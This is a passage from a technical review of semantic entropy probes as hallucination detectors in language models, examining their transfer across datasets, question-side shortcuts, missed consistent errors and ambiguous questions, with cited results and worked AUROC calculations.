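Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that semantic entropy, unlike correctness, is internal to the model. They also use this to explain why entropy is easier to predict. The second is that accuracy probes learn features specific to their training data. For instance, a probe might detect a field in which the model is usually right, but that field may rarely appear in other datasets.

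Noisy correctness labels are part of the first explanation, but random grading errors can't explain a gap that appears only when the dataset changes. Such errors would also hurt an accuracy probe on familiar questions, where the two kinds of probe detected errors about equally well.

Grading errors that follow a pattern within a dataset could explain the lead. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by their word overlap with the reference answer and long ones with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. *From Signals to Transfer* compared several ways of labelling the training answers and found that accuracy probes did best with labels from a language model. Better labels might be one reason the lead for Llama-2-70B fell from 7.9 points on short answers to 2.2 on long ones. But the long-answer experiments also used half as many training questions, and the lead for Llama-3-70B was still 6.2 points with model-graded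 answers.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *U-Space* that accuracy probes learn features peculiar to a dataset. They tested five supervised detectors on three recent reasoning models, using four benchmarks that covered trivia, two sets of exam questions and olympiad mathematics. They fitted each detector on 256 graded responses from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose its settings, and applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks. One detector is a logistic regression that they attribute to Kossen and colleagues, but they trained it on correctness, so it is an accuracy probe.

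| Model | Logistic regression, same benchmark | Logistic regression, other benchmarks | Mass-mean probe, other benchmarks | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.810 | 0.649 | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Magistral Small | 0.754 | 0.616 | 0.686 | 0.658 |

The logistic regression scored about 10 to 13 points higher than sampled semantic entropy on the benchmark it was trained on, but about 4 points lower on the others. Some probes failed completely on new kinds of questions. For Magistral Small, a probe trained on trivia scored 0.420 on olympiad mathematics, so it tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. Other probes transferred with almost no loss. For Gemma 4, a probe trained on graduate-level exam questions scored 0.836 on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.837 for one trained on those problems.

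The mass-mean probe in the table uses the same correctness labels, but scores a response by its position along the mean difference between right and wrong answers. Its AUROC fell by only 1.4 to 4.1 points on new benchmarks, although it started lower than the logistic regression's. Correctness labels alone therefore don't make a probe transfer badly. The fitting method also matters, and a logistic regression with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can easily fit patterns specific to its training data. Kossen and colleagues compared only logistic regressions, so a simpler accuracy probe might remove part of their seven-point gap.

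*From Signals to Transfer* also found that more flexible classifiers generally did worse on new datasets. Probes on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage on these datasets, while probes on some summaries of the model's output probabilities kept more of their performance. This fits the idea that information about uncertainty carries over better than the other information in a hidden state.

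The semantic entropy probes' lead could also come from the wording of the questions. Some features of a question predict its entropy in any dataset. For example, a question that asks for a year has many possible answers, while one that offers two options has few. A probe could learn to estimate the number of plausible answers from the wording and apply that skill to a new dataset without detecting the model's uncertainty at all.

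### The model's state or the kind of question?

The probes may have relied on such a cue on BioASQ. Kossen and colleagues noticed that probes for Llama-2-7B predicted its semantic entropy very well on this dataset, even from early layers. They think this is probably because BioASQ, unlike their other datasets, has many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy. Llama-2-7B was often uncertain about the other questions, so a probe could reach a high AUROC just by recognising yes-or-no questions.

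The artefact can also hide real uncertainty. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", its semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With a threshold above 0.69, every yes-or-no question gets the label "low", even when the model gives each answer about half the time and so is wrong about half the time.

Suppose 30 of 100 questions are of this type and all have low labels, while 56 of the other 70 have high labels. A detector that picks up only the question type ranks each high-entropy question above 30 of the 44 low-entropy ones and ties with the remaining 14. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (30 + 7) / 44, or 0.84.

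The topic of a question can work in the same way. Take 100 questions about geography, of which 20 have high entropy, and 100 about medieval history, of which 80 do. A probe outputs 0.2 for every geography question and 0.8 for every history question. If we pick one high-entropy and one low-entropy question at random, there are three possible outcomes:

- The high-entropy question is about history and the low-entropy one about geography (64% of pairs). The probe ranks them correctly.
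- Both are about the same topic (32%). The probe ties, which counts as half a success.
- The high-entropy question is about geography and the low-entropy one about history (4%). The probe ranks them the wrong way round.

The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which would look respectable in a paper. But the probe can't distinguish easy history questions from hard ones, so its AUROC would be 0.5 on a test set of only medieval history questions. It also can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

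#### Measuring the shortcut

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how far cues of this kind can take a detector. They call their measure the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). It comes from a second classifier that never sees the language model's hidden states:

1. Record whether LLaMA-3-8B answers each question correctly.
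2. Convert the text of each question into a vector with sBERT, a sentence-embedding model of only 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a classifier to predict from this vector whether LLaMA-3-8B will be right.

The AUROC of that classifier on test questions is the AQE. The contribution of the model's own state is then what remains:

model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe on hidden states − AQE

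The reasoning is that sBERT can recognise a question's topic and type but knows few facts itself and nothing about what LLaMA-3-8B knows.

Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.667 to 0.826. Seo and colleagues then removed some of the cues from four of the datasets by leaving out certain question types, by testing on topics that were absent from the training set, or both. The probe in this comparison is a small neural network that reads a hidden state before the model answers. The differences below are calculated before rounding:

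| Dataset | AQE (question text only) | Probe on hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, new topics and fewer question types | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA without comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
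| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

For the original versions of Mintaka and HotpotQA, Seo and colleagues report differences of 8.5 and 12.2 points. They appear to have subtracted scores that belong to another dataset, HaluEval, so the table uses recalculated values.

ParaRel is the most striking case. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, but a classifier that saw only the wording of the question reached 0.826. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe was only 2.9 points better than the text classifier. One cause is incomplete answer keys. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to questions about someone's field tend to be marked wrong. Semantic entropy labels don't depend on the answer key, but they may have a similar bias, since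 models also tend to give varied answers to questions with several valid ones.

When the topics changed, the probe's AUROC on ParaRel fell by 18 points and the AQE fell by 25, so a loss of shortcuts is a plausible reason for much of the probe's decline. A much simpler signal held up better. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. On ParaRel, this score's AUROC rose from 0.692 on the original test to 0.731 on the new topics, where it beat the probe.

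The subtraction only roughly separates the two sources of information, because they overlap. If a model lacks information about medieval history, a probe that detects its uncertainty and a classifier that recognises the topic will make many of the same predictions. AQE attributes all of that shared success to the question. It can also understate the question's contribution, since sBERT may miss cues in the wording that the larger model's hidden states contain. A high AQE shows that shortcuts are enough to reach a given score, but doesn't prove that a particular probe uses them.

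The main limit in applying Seo and colleagues' result to semantic entropy probes is that they predicted correctness, not semantic entropy. The share of a semantic entropy probe's fidelity that comes from the question could be larger or smaller than the share they found. Training the sBERT classifier on the probe's existing high and low entropy labels would be an easy way to measure it, and would need no new samples from the language model.

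### Adding the answer to the prompt

Kossen and colleagues' best reply to the shortcut objection is an experiment that keeps the question the same but changes the information given to the model. TriviaQA provides a passage with each question that makes the answer easy to find. They normally left this passage out, but here they put it before the question and compared Llama-2-7B's behaviour with and without it.

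Adding the passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's scores, which had clustered around 0.9, also shifted downwards, even though its training data contained no passages. A probe that relied only on the topic or type of the question should give the same score with or without the passage.

The 26% accuracy is odd because the paper's appendix gives Llama-2-7B 64.8% on TriviaQA with short answers and no passage, and Kossen and colleagues don't explain the difference. The entropy figure fits the lower accuracy better. If accuracy were 64.8%, the questions the model got right would have to average 1.59 nats, about the entropy of five equally common answers, even if every question it got wrong had the ten-sample maximum of 2.30 nats. The experiment therefore probably used different questions, a different prompt or different grading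 from the main tests. Uncertainty was also unusually high at the start, which left plenty of room for the score to fall.

A larger problem is that the passage also makes the input much longer, adds the label "Context:", and lets the model copy an answer instead of recalling one. The probe might respond to any of these changes. An irrelevant passage of the same length would be a good control, but Kossen and colleagues did not run it. If an article about volcanoes came before a question about a film director, the model would still be unable to answer, and its semantic entropy should stay high. The probe's output would stay near 0.9 if it follows semantic entropy, but would fall as before if it reacts to the presence of a passage.

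The published comparison is also between averages, so a probe could reproduce the shift by lowering its output by the same amount for every question that has a passage. The model still got 22% of the questions wrong with the passage, so it probably remained uncertain about some questions. A more demanding test would check whether the probe scores those questions higher than the others, and it could use the data from the original experiment.

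The experiment rules out the possibility that the probe relies only on the question. But questions usually come without a passage, and the experiment doesn't establish how much of the score comes from the question's wording in that case.

### New domains

In their paper on selective prediction, Phillips and colleagues trained semantic entropy probes separately on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. They used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with 700 training and 150 test questions for each combination of model and dataset. These probes never moved to another dataset, so the results show how the recipe fares in each domain when the developer retrains it:

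| Questions | Sampled semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

On the medical exam questions, the semantic entropy probe's AUROC exceeded chance by only 54% as much as sampling's did, compared with 75% on trivia and 86% on BioASQ. The worst case was Ministral 8B, whose probe scored 0.539, compared with 0.772 for sampling. The individual scores are imprecise because the test sets are small, and the models answered only about a fifth of the medical questions correctly. Still, retraining a probe on the target kind of question doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. The small loss on BioASQ may be partly due to its yes-or-no questions, if the sample included them.

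Domains also differ in how much semantic entropy is normal. *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents* (2025) measured it in six domains and found clear differences in the median and spread, while values within a domain were fairly consistent. This is another reason a probe may learn to recognize the domain. A threshold chosen on one kind of question may also fail on another, even if the probe's ranking carries over.

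The transfer results of Kossen and colleagues are all AUROCs, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen in one domain works in another. Suppose a probe's outputs on trivia are around 0.2 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, and on medical questions around 0.7 and 0.9. The AUROC could be the same in both domains, but a threshold of 0.5 that works on trivia would flag nearly every medical answer.

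### New prompts and languages

Changing the prompt changes the hidden states, even if the question stays the same. *From Signals to Transfer* asked two models to answer multiple-choice questions directly, with a one-sentence explanation, or with longer reasoning. Accuracy probes were generally worst with the one-sentence explanation, although the models' answers were no less accurate. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. A probe's quality therefore depends on the style of prompt, but this comparison doesn't show whether a probe trained with one style works with another.

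The ending of the prompt is a particular concern for semantic entropy probes that read the last prompt token. Kossen and colleagues' prompts end with "Answer:", whereas a chat application usually ends the user's turn with its own special markers. A developer should therefore collect the training hidden states with the exact template the application will use.

Tests across languages have also mostly used labels other than semantic entropy. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains linear probes to recognise hallucinated text in Hindi or English, then tests them at the same layer and token position on Hinglish, which mixes the two. *CrossHallu* (2026) examines more broadly whether a model's internal hallucination signals generalise across languages and domains.

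Adapting these tests to semantic entropy would require an extra check on the labels. A model asked a question in Hinglish might give the same answer once in Hindi and once in English. An entailment model that handles only English well could put the two in separate clusters. The reference value would then be wrong, so the probe would seem to fail.

### New versions of the model

Developers update models often, and relabelling thousands of questions each time is inconvenient. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) takes probes that detect unsafe prompts in a base model and applies them unchanged to versions that have had further training. It reports that the probes can still work even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts has rotated.

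The paper measures the loss with d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by their spread:

share kept = d′ of the old probe on the new model / d′ of a probe trained on the new model

Suppose each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same spread along the old and new directions, and the only change is that the direction separating the classes rotates by an angle θ. A probe using the old direction then keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the separation, so if a probe using the new direction would have an AUROC of 0.86, the old probe would score 0.70, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

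Transfer between versions of a model is harder for semantic entropy probes than for safety probes. The correct label for an unsafe prompt is the same for every version, but the semantic entropy of a question can change with further training. Training may teach the model the answer, or make it repeat one answer more consistently, and either would lower the entropy. An old probe would then have to predict different entropy values from hidden states that have also rotated.

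A developer can check for both problems by sampling ten answers from the new version to each of, say, 300 questions, for a total of 3,000 generations. Comparing the old probe's scores with the resulting labels shows whether its ranking and threshold still hold.

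## Which errors does semantic entropy miss, and does the probe miss them too?

Semantic entropy is an imperfect indicator of errors, so even a probe that predicted it exactly would miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the entropy is zero. If a question has several right answers, the entropy can be high even when the model makes no mistake. Each question also has only one entropy, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same score as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" Real probes also predict semantic entropy imperfectly, which can make these problems worse but may sometimes offset them.

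### Errors that the model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts a wrong answer as a consistent error only if the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

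The number of consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right answer with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the chance that ten samples all repeat the wrong answer rises from 11% to 55%. The same error could therefore count as consistent in one study and as varied in another that uses a higher temperature.

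#### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model demonstrably can answer. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries:

1. Ask each question six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. Keep it only if all six answers are right.
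2. Ask it again after a preamble. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob needs only a pass mark on a hard test, and the text contains deliberate typing errors.
3. Keep the questions that the model now gets wrong.
4. Measure the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples at temperature 1.
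5. For each measure, choose the threshold that minimises the number of certain wrong answers plus the number of uncertain right ones, using equal numbers of wrong and right answers.

Even with this threshold, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, sampling at temperature 0.5 instead of 1 raised this share. In one example, the instruction-tuned Llama model normally output that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride. After the child's preamble, it output hydrogen gas instead, with a first-token probability of 0.98 and near-zero semantic entropy. A different prompt produced the right answer, but resampling the same prompt did not.

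Some of these errors may be right answers that the answer key doesn't list, and two of the six printed examples look like this. Gemma gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, where the key has "biodiversity". Its instruction-tuned version said that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is true of the 2018 series, but the key names June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. Faulty keys probably account for a larger share of the certain errors than of the uncertain ones, because a model is more likely to be certain when it is right.

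*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 56 everyday prompts. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as certain. By semantic entropy at temperature 1, the share was 11.2% on TriviaQA and 20.0% on Natural Questions for Mistral-7B, and 22.8% and 31.2% for its instruction-tuned version. As in the earlier paper, lowering the temperature to 0.5 made more errors count as certain. Errors that counted as certain also recurred across prompts more often than randomly chosen errors, so they aren't just noise around the threshold.

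These percentages cover only a small part of the models' errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts, and everyday prompts then made it fail on about 5% of those, or 3.4% of all questions. It never answered another 30.6% correctly. The certainty analysis left out those questions, so the results in either paper can't show what share of all errors semantic entropy misses.

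#### One cluster, many wrong answers

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per query at temperature 1 on most of their seven benchmarks. Among all queries with a hallucinated response, the share whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial reports.

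This share limits how well semantic entropy can detect errors. Let q be the share of wrong answers with zero entropy. In the best case, every right answer also has zero entropy, so the wrong answers with zero entropy tie with the right ones and the other wrong answers rank above them:

highest possible AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

The limit is 0.805 when q is 0.39 and 0.505 when q is 0.99. Semantic entropy scored 0.492 for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, close to the second limit.

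The 99% almost certainly overstates how often the model repeated the same error, because Pawar and colleagues grouped responses by embedding similarity instead of entailment. Two long summaries that confuse different companies or figures can have nearly identical embeddings and end up in one cluster. A graded measure that used the same similarities without clustering scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4, so the samples must have differed in some informative way that clustering removed. This doesn't hold for every model, since the graded measure scored only 0.468 for GPT-4.1-mini.

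Common misconceptions are a clearer example of errors that semantic entropy can miss, because the texts that models learn from often repeat them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using five samples per question. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. Probes trained on correctness scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

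#### When all the samples agree

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides data for estimating how often an answer is wrong when all the sampled answers match. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve for semantic entropy on questions whose samples all form one cluster. Every such question has an entropy of zero, so this area equals the share of right answers, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of wrong ones.

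| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic energy on these questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA (Chinese) | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA (Chinese) | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

Unanimity is therefore weak evidence of correctness for some combinations of model and dataset.

The last column gives the results of Ma and colleagues' alternative to semantic entropy. Semantic energy uses the same samples and clusters but replaces probabilities with logits, the raw scores that a network gives each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between them. Logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that large logits indicate plenty of relevant training, so information about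 the model's knowledge disappears when softmax discards their overall size. For a cluster C from n samples:

energy(C) = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in s), summed over all answers s in C

Higher energy means more uncertainty. Unlike semantic entropy, energy can differ between two questions that both have unanimous samples. Its average AUROC in the table is 0.63, compared with exactly 0.5 for semantic entropy, so it carries some information about errors even when the answers don't vary. Ma and colleagues compared energy only with semantic entropy, so their result doesn't show that logits work better than ordinary token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues found a similar signal in token probabilities. Within single clusters, the median token uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven benchmarks.

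### Variety without error

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be an anagram or dyslexia. A model that gives each answer half the time has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, although both answers are defensible. Pawar and colleagues cite a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, for which the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction.

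Answers that differ only in precision can also raise the score. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", which end up in separate clusters.

Ambiguous questions are common in the datasets used to study semantic entropy. More than half of the Google queries examined in AmbigQA were ambiguous, as are about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy, predict errors better on unambiguous questions. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy when ambiguity was low, but was similar for low- and high-entropy questions when ambiguity was high. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, likewise warns that measures of total uncertainty perform significantly worse when queries are ambiguous.

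#### Uncertainty from the question and from missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or from real randomness, as with the anagram question. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. A question about an obscure chemist's year of birth produces epistemic uncertainty because it has one right answer that the model hasn't learned.

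Ma and colleagues claim that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. The standard Bayesian decomposition, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) set out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, gives this claim some support. It imagines many models that all fit the training data:

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. If every model splits its answers evenly between A and B, the total is 0.69 nats and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models always answer A and the other half always answer B, the total is still 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic. Semantic entropy uses samples from a single model, so it can measure the entropy within that model but not the disagreement between models.

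But a single model's answers can also vary because it lacks knowledge. A model that has never seen the chemist's year of birth may spread its samples over many plausible years. The question is unambiguous, and the variation would disappear if the model learned the fact, so this uncertainty is epistemic by the plain definition, which Ma and colleagues also use. Their main example, a model that gives five matching wrong answers, proves that semantic entropy misses some epistemic uncertainty, but not that it misses all of it.

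Two experiments also count against the claim. In one, Kossen and colleagues added passages containing the answers, and semantic entropy fell sharply. Supplying missing knowledge probably caused most of the drop, since TriviaQA questions are mostly unambiguous, though the passages may also have cleared up some ambiguities.

The other evidence comes from Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who tested how well various scores identify ambiguous questions. Semantic entropy should do this well if it measures only ambiguity, but its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.54 on AmbigQA, 0.56 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on a small set of questions with conflicting evidence. Semantic energy scored 0.54, 0.57 and 0.52, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty either.

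*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) describes semantic uncertainty as more like aleatoric uncertainty, a position close to Ma and colleagues'. But it defines semantic uncertainty as the multiplicity of a prompt's possible meanings and continuations, so the classification follows largely from the definition.

Separating the two kinds takes extra work. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an approach based on clarifying the question:

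total entropy = entropy that clarification removes (aleatoric) + average entropy that remains (epistemic)

For the anagram question, a model might always say "anagram" once the question specifies a word puzzle and always say "dyslexia" once it specifies a reading disorder. Clarification would then remove all 0.69 nats of entropy. The question about the chemist's year of birth has nothing to clarify, so all its entropy remains. With five clarifications and ten samples for each, this method needs 50 answers per question.

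### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. If a model answers "Canberra" six times out of ten and "Melbourne" once, both answers get the same score. This limits error detection even for a score that equals each question's exact error rate. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the other half. Such a score would have an AUROC of 0.78. Improving on that requires telling right answers from wrong ones within the harder half.

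A semantic entropy probe that reads the last prompt token has the same limit. A probe that reads the last answer token could in principle do better, but it isn't trained to. Kossen and colleagues used one greedy answer per question, so the training data never included both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Adding more answers wouldn't help, because "Canberra" and "Melbourne" would have the same label, and any difference between their scores would increase the training loss for at least one of them.

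The scores may still differ if the probe learns to detect unlikely answers rather than wrong ones. It could learn this because greedy answers to high-entropy questions tend to have low probabilities. It would then rate "Melbourne" as riskier than "Canberra" in the example above. But if the model said "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" three times, the probe would rate "Canberra" as riskier, even though it is the right answer.

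Accuracy probes don't have this limit, because their labels can differ between answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested one both across questions and across answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It solved logic puzzles step by step, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning in answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

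Across questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Much of the probe's score may reflect how hard each puzzle is. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, the probe scored 0.683, while token probabilities combined with simple facts such as the length of the required proof scored 0.681.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 pairs (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the simple features. So the probe detected something about the individual answer, but a classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%. The probe succeeded mostly on pairs where the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner, which suggests that it detected hasty reasoning.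 On school mathematics problems and on a related model, the results were too uncertain to show an effect.

A developer can run the same comparison on a semantic entropy probe by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the questions that get both right and wrong answers. At the last prompt token, every pair will tie. At the last answer token, a result well above 50% would mean the probe has learned a useful cue by accident.

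### What a probe does with ambiguous questions

Like semantic entropy itself, a semantic entropy probe very probably tends to flag harmless variety in answers. Ambiguous questions often have high entropy, so their training labels are often "high", and those labels don't record whether the varied answers were right. If the probe learns to recognise ambiguity, it should give ambiguous questions higher scores. It may then also give a high score to an unambiguous question with similar wording.

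The hidden states contain some information that could correct this. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained logistic regressions to recognise ambiguous questions from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states and reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the regressions reached only 0.54 to 0.56.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used estimates of ambiguity to improve error prediction. They trained one error predictor on ambiguous questions and another on unambiguous ones, and mixed their outputs according to the estimated probability a that the question is ambiguous:

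error score = (1 − a) × unambiguous predictor + a × ambiguous predictor

If a is 0.8 and the two predictors give 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.5, so the high uncertainty counts for less. Adding information about ambiguity raised the prediction-rejection ratio of some uncertainty measures by more than 10 points. That ratio measures how much a system gains by declining the answers it rates as riskiest. A developer could use a semantic entropy probe's output in the same way, but would need graded answers and examples labelled for ambiguity, neither of which the probe alone requires.

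### Whether a probe can catch repeated errors

There is reason to expect the probe to miss the same consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. A consistent error has near-zero entropy, so it gets the same "low" training label as a question the model always gets right. Training pushes the probe to give both a low score. A probe that matched its labels perfectly would never flag a consistent error.

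The probe might not miss all the same errors, because it predicts semantic entropy imperfectly. A linear probe can't learn a separate score for every question, so it gives similar scores to questions with similar hidden states. If the model repeats the same wrong answer to one question but varies its answers to questions with similar hidden states, the probe may give that question a high score despite its low entropy. Phillips and colleagues suggested this kind of smoothing to explain why their student network could give different scores to questions whose sampled answers all agreed. Smoothing can also correct noisy labels, since ten samples sometimes agree by chance.

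Suppose a probe can distinguish obscure topics from familiar ones but nothing else:

| Questions | Varied answers | Same wrong answer every time | Same right answer every time | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on obscure topics | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 100 on familiar topics | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0.1 |

The probe's score for each question is the share of questions in its row with varied answers. This score separates the 30 consistent errors from the 100 consistently right answers with an AUROC of 0.84, while semantic entropy scores 0.5 because all 130 have an entropy of zero. The probe's fidelity, its AUROC for separating varied from unvaried answers, is only 0.77. A more faithful probe would be worse at catching these errors, because the probe catches them only by giving different scores to answers with the same semantic entropy.

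The benefit depends on where the consistent errors are. If 25 of them were about familiar topics and 5 about obscure ones, with the row totals unchanged, the AUROC would fall to 0.41, worse than guessing. Common misconceptions may follow this pattern, since they often concern everyday subjects. Other consistent errors seem to be specific to one model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Such errors could come from patchy knowledge of obscure topics, where smoothing would help, but the overlap figure isn't enough to show that.

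#### Evidence from other probes

Smoothing can help only if hidden states differ between consistent errors and correct answers. Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why they might. A model computes token probabilities from hidden states, the distribution over meanings follows from those probabilities, and each step can lose information but not add it. In a single example from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample, but its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

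Tan and colleagues provide much more evidence, although their probes are accuracy probes. They trained and tested detectors on two kinds of dataset. One contained right answers and consistent errors, and the other contained right answers and errors that varied between samples. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two question sets:

| Method | Consistent errors | Varied errors |
|---|---|---|
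| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Tan and colleagues selected consistent errors for their lack of variation, so semantic entropy is bound to miss them. Its score falls slightly below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and therefore get higher entropy than the errors. The accuracy probes also do worse on consistent errors than on varied ones, but they stay well above chance, so the hidden states must contain some information about consistent errors.

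In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern for errors on questions the models could answer correctly. Certainty-based methods did much worse on errors the models made with high certainty than on errors overall, while a linear accuracy probe did only slightly worse. Raising the share of high-certainty errors in the probe's training data to 65% improved its results on them.

These successes may not carry over to semantic entropy probes. The accuracy probes were trained on labels that mark consistent errors as wrong, and in Tan and colleagues' experiment the training data contained no other kind of error. Entropy labels group consistent errors with the right answers. A semantic entropy probe could therefore detect the trace these errors leave only if that trace resembles the pattern that goes with varied answers.

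No one appears to have published a direct test of semantic entropy probes on consistent errors. The self-distillation study gives a small hint, since Phillips and colleagues' probe beat sampling on exam questions for one of the seven models, Qwen3 4B. Smoothing over consistent errors could explain this, but so could chance.

A developer who has already sampled and graded answers can test directly whether the probe catches errors that semantic entropy misses. The developer keeps only the questions with unanimous samples and checks whether the probe scores the wrong answers above the right ones. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions because it is zero for all of them. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, the standard error for a probe that does no better than chance is about 0.03, so an AUROC of 0.60 would be clear evidence that the probe catches some of the errors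 that sampling misses. A classifier given only the text of the questions would again be a useful control.

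## Do the probes work for long answers and step-by-step reasoning?

Most results so far come from answers of a few words. Kossen and colleagues also tested what they called long answers, but these were single sentences of about 100 characters, compared with about 15 for the short ones. For paragraphs and long reasoning, the main studies train probes to predict whether statements or answers are correct. These studies are good evidence for probing hidden states, but much weaker evidence for using semantic entropy as the training target.

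### One-sentence answers

Kossen and colleagues asked Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B to answer each question in one brief but complete sentence. The probes still separated high from low semantic entropy well at both token positions, though the paper gives these results only as curves.

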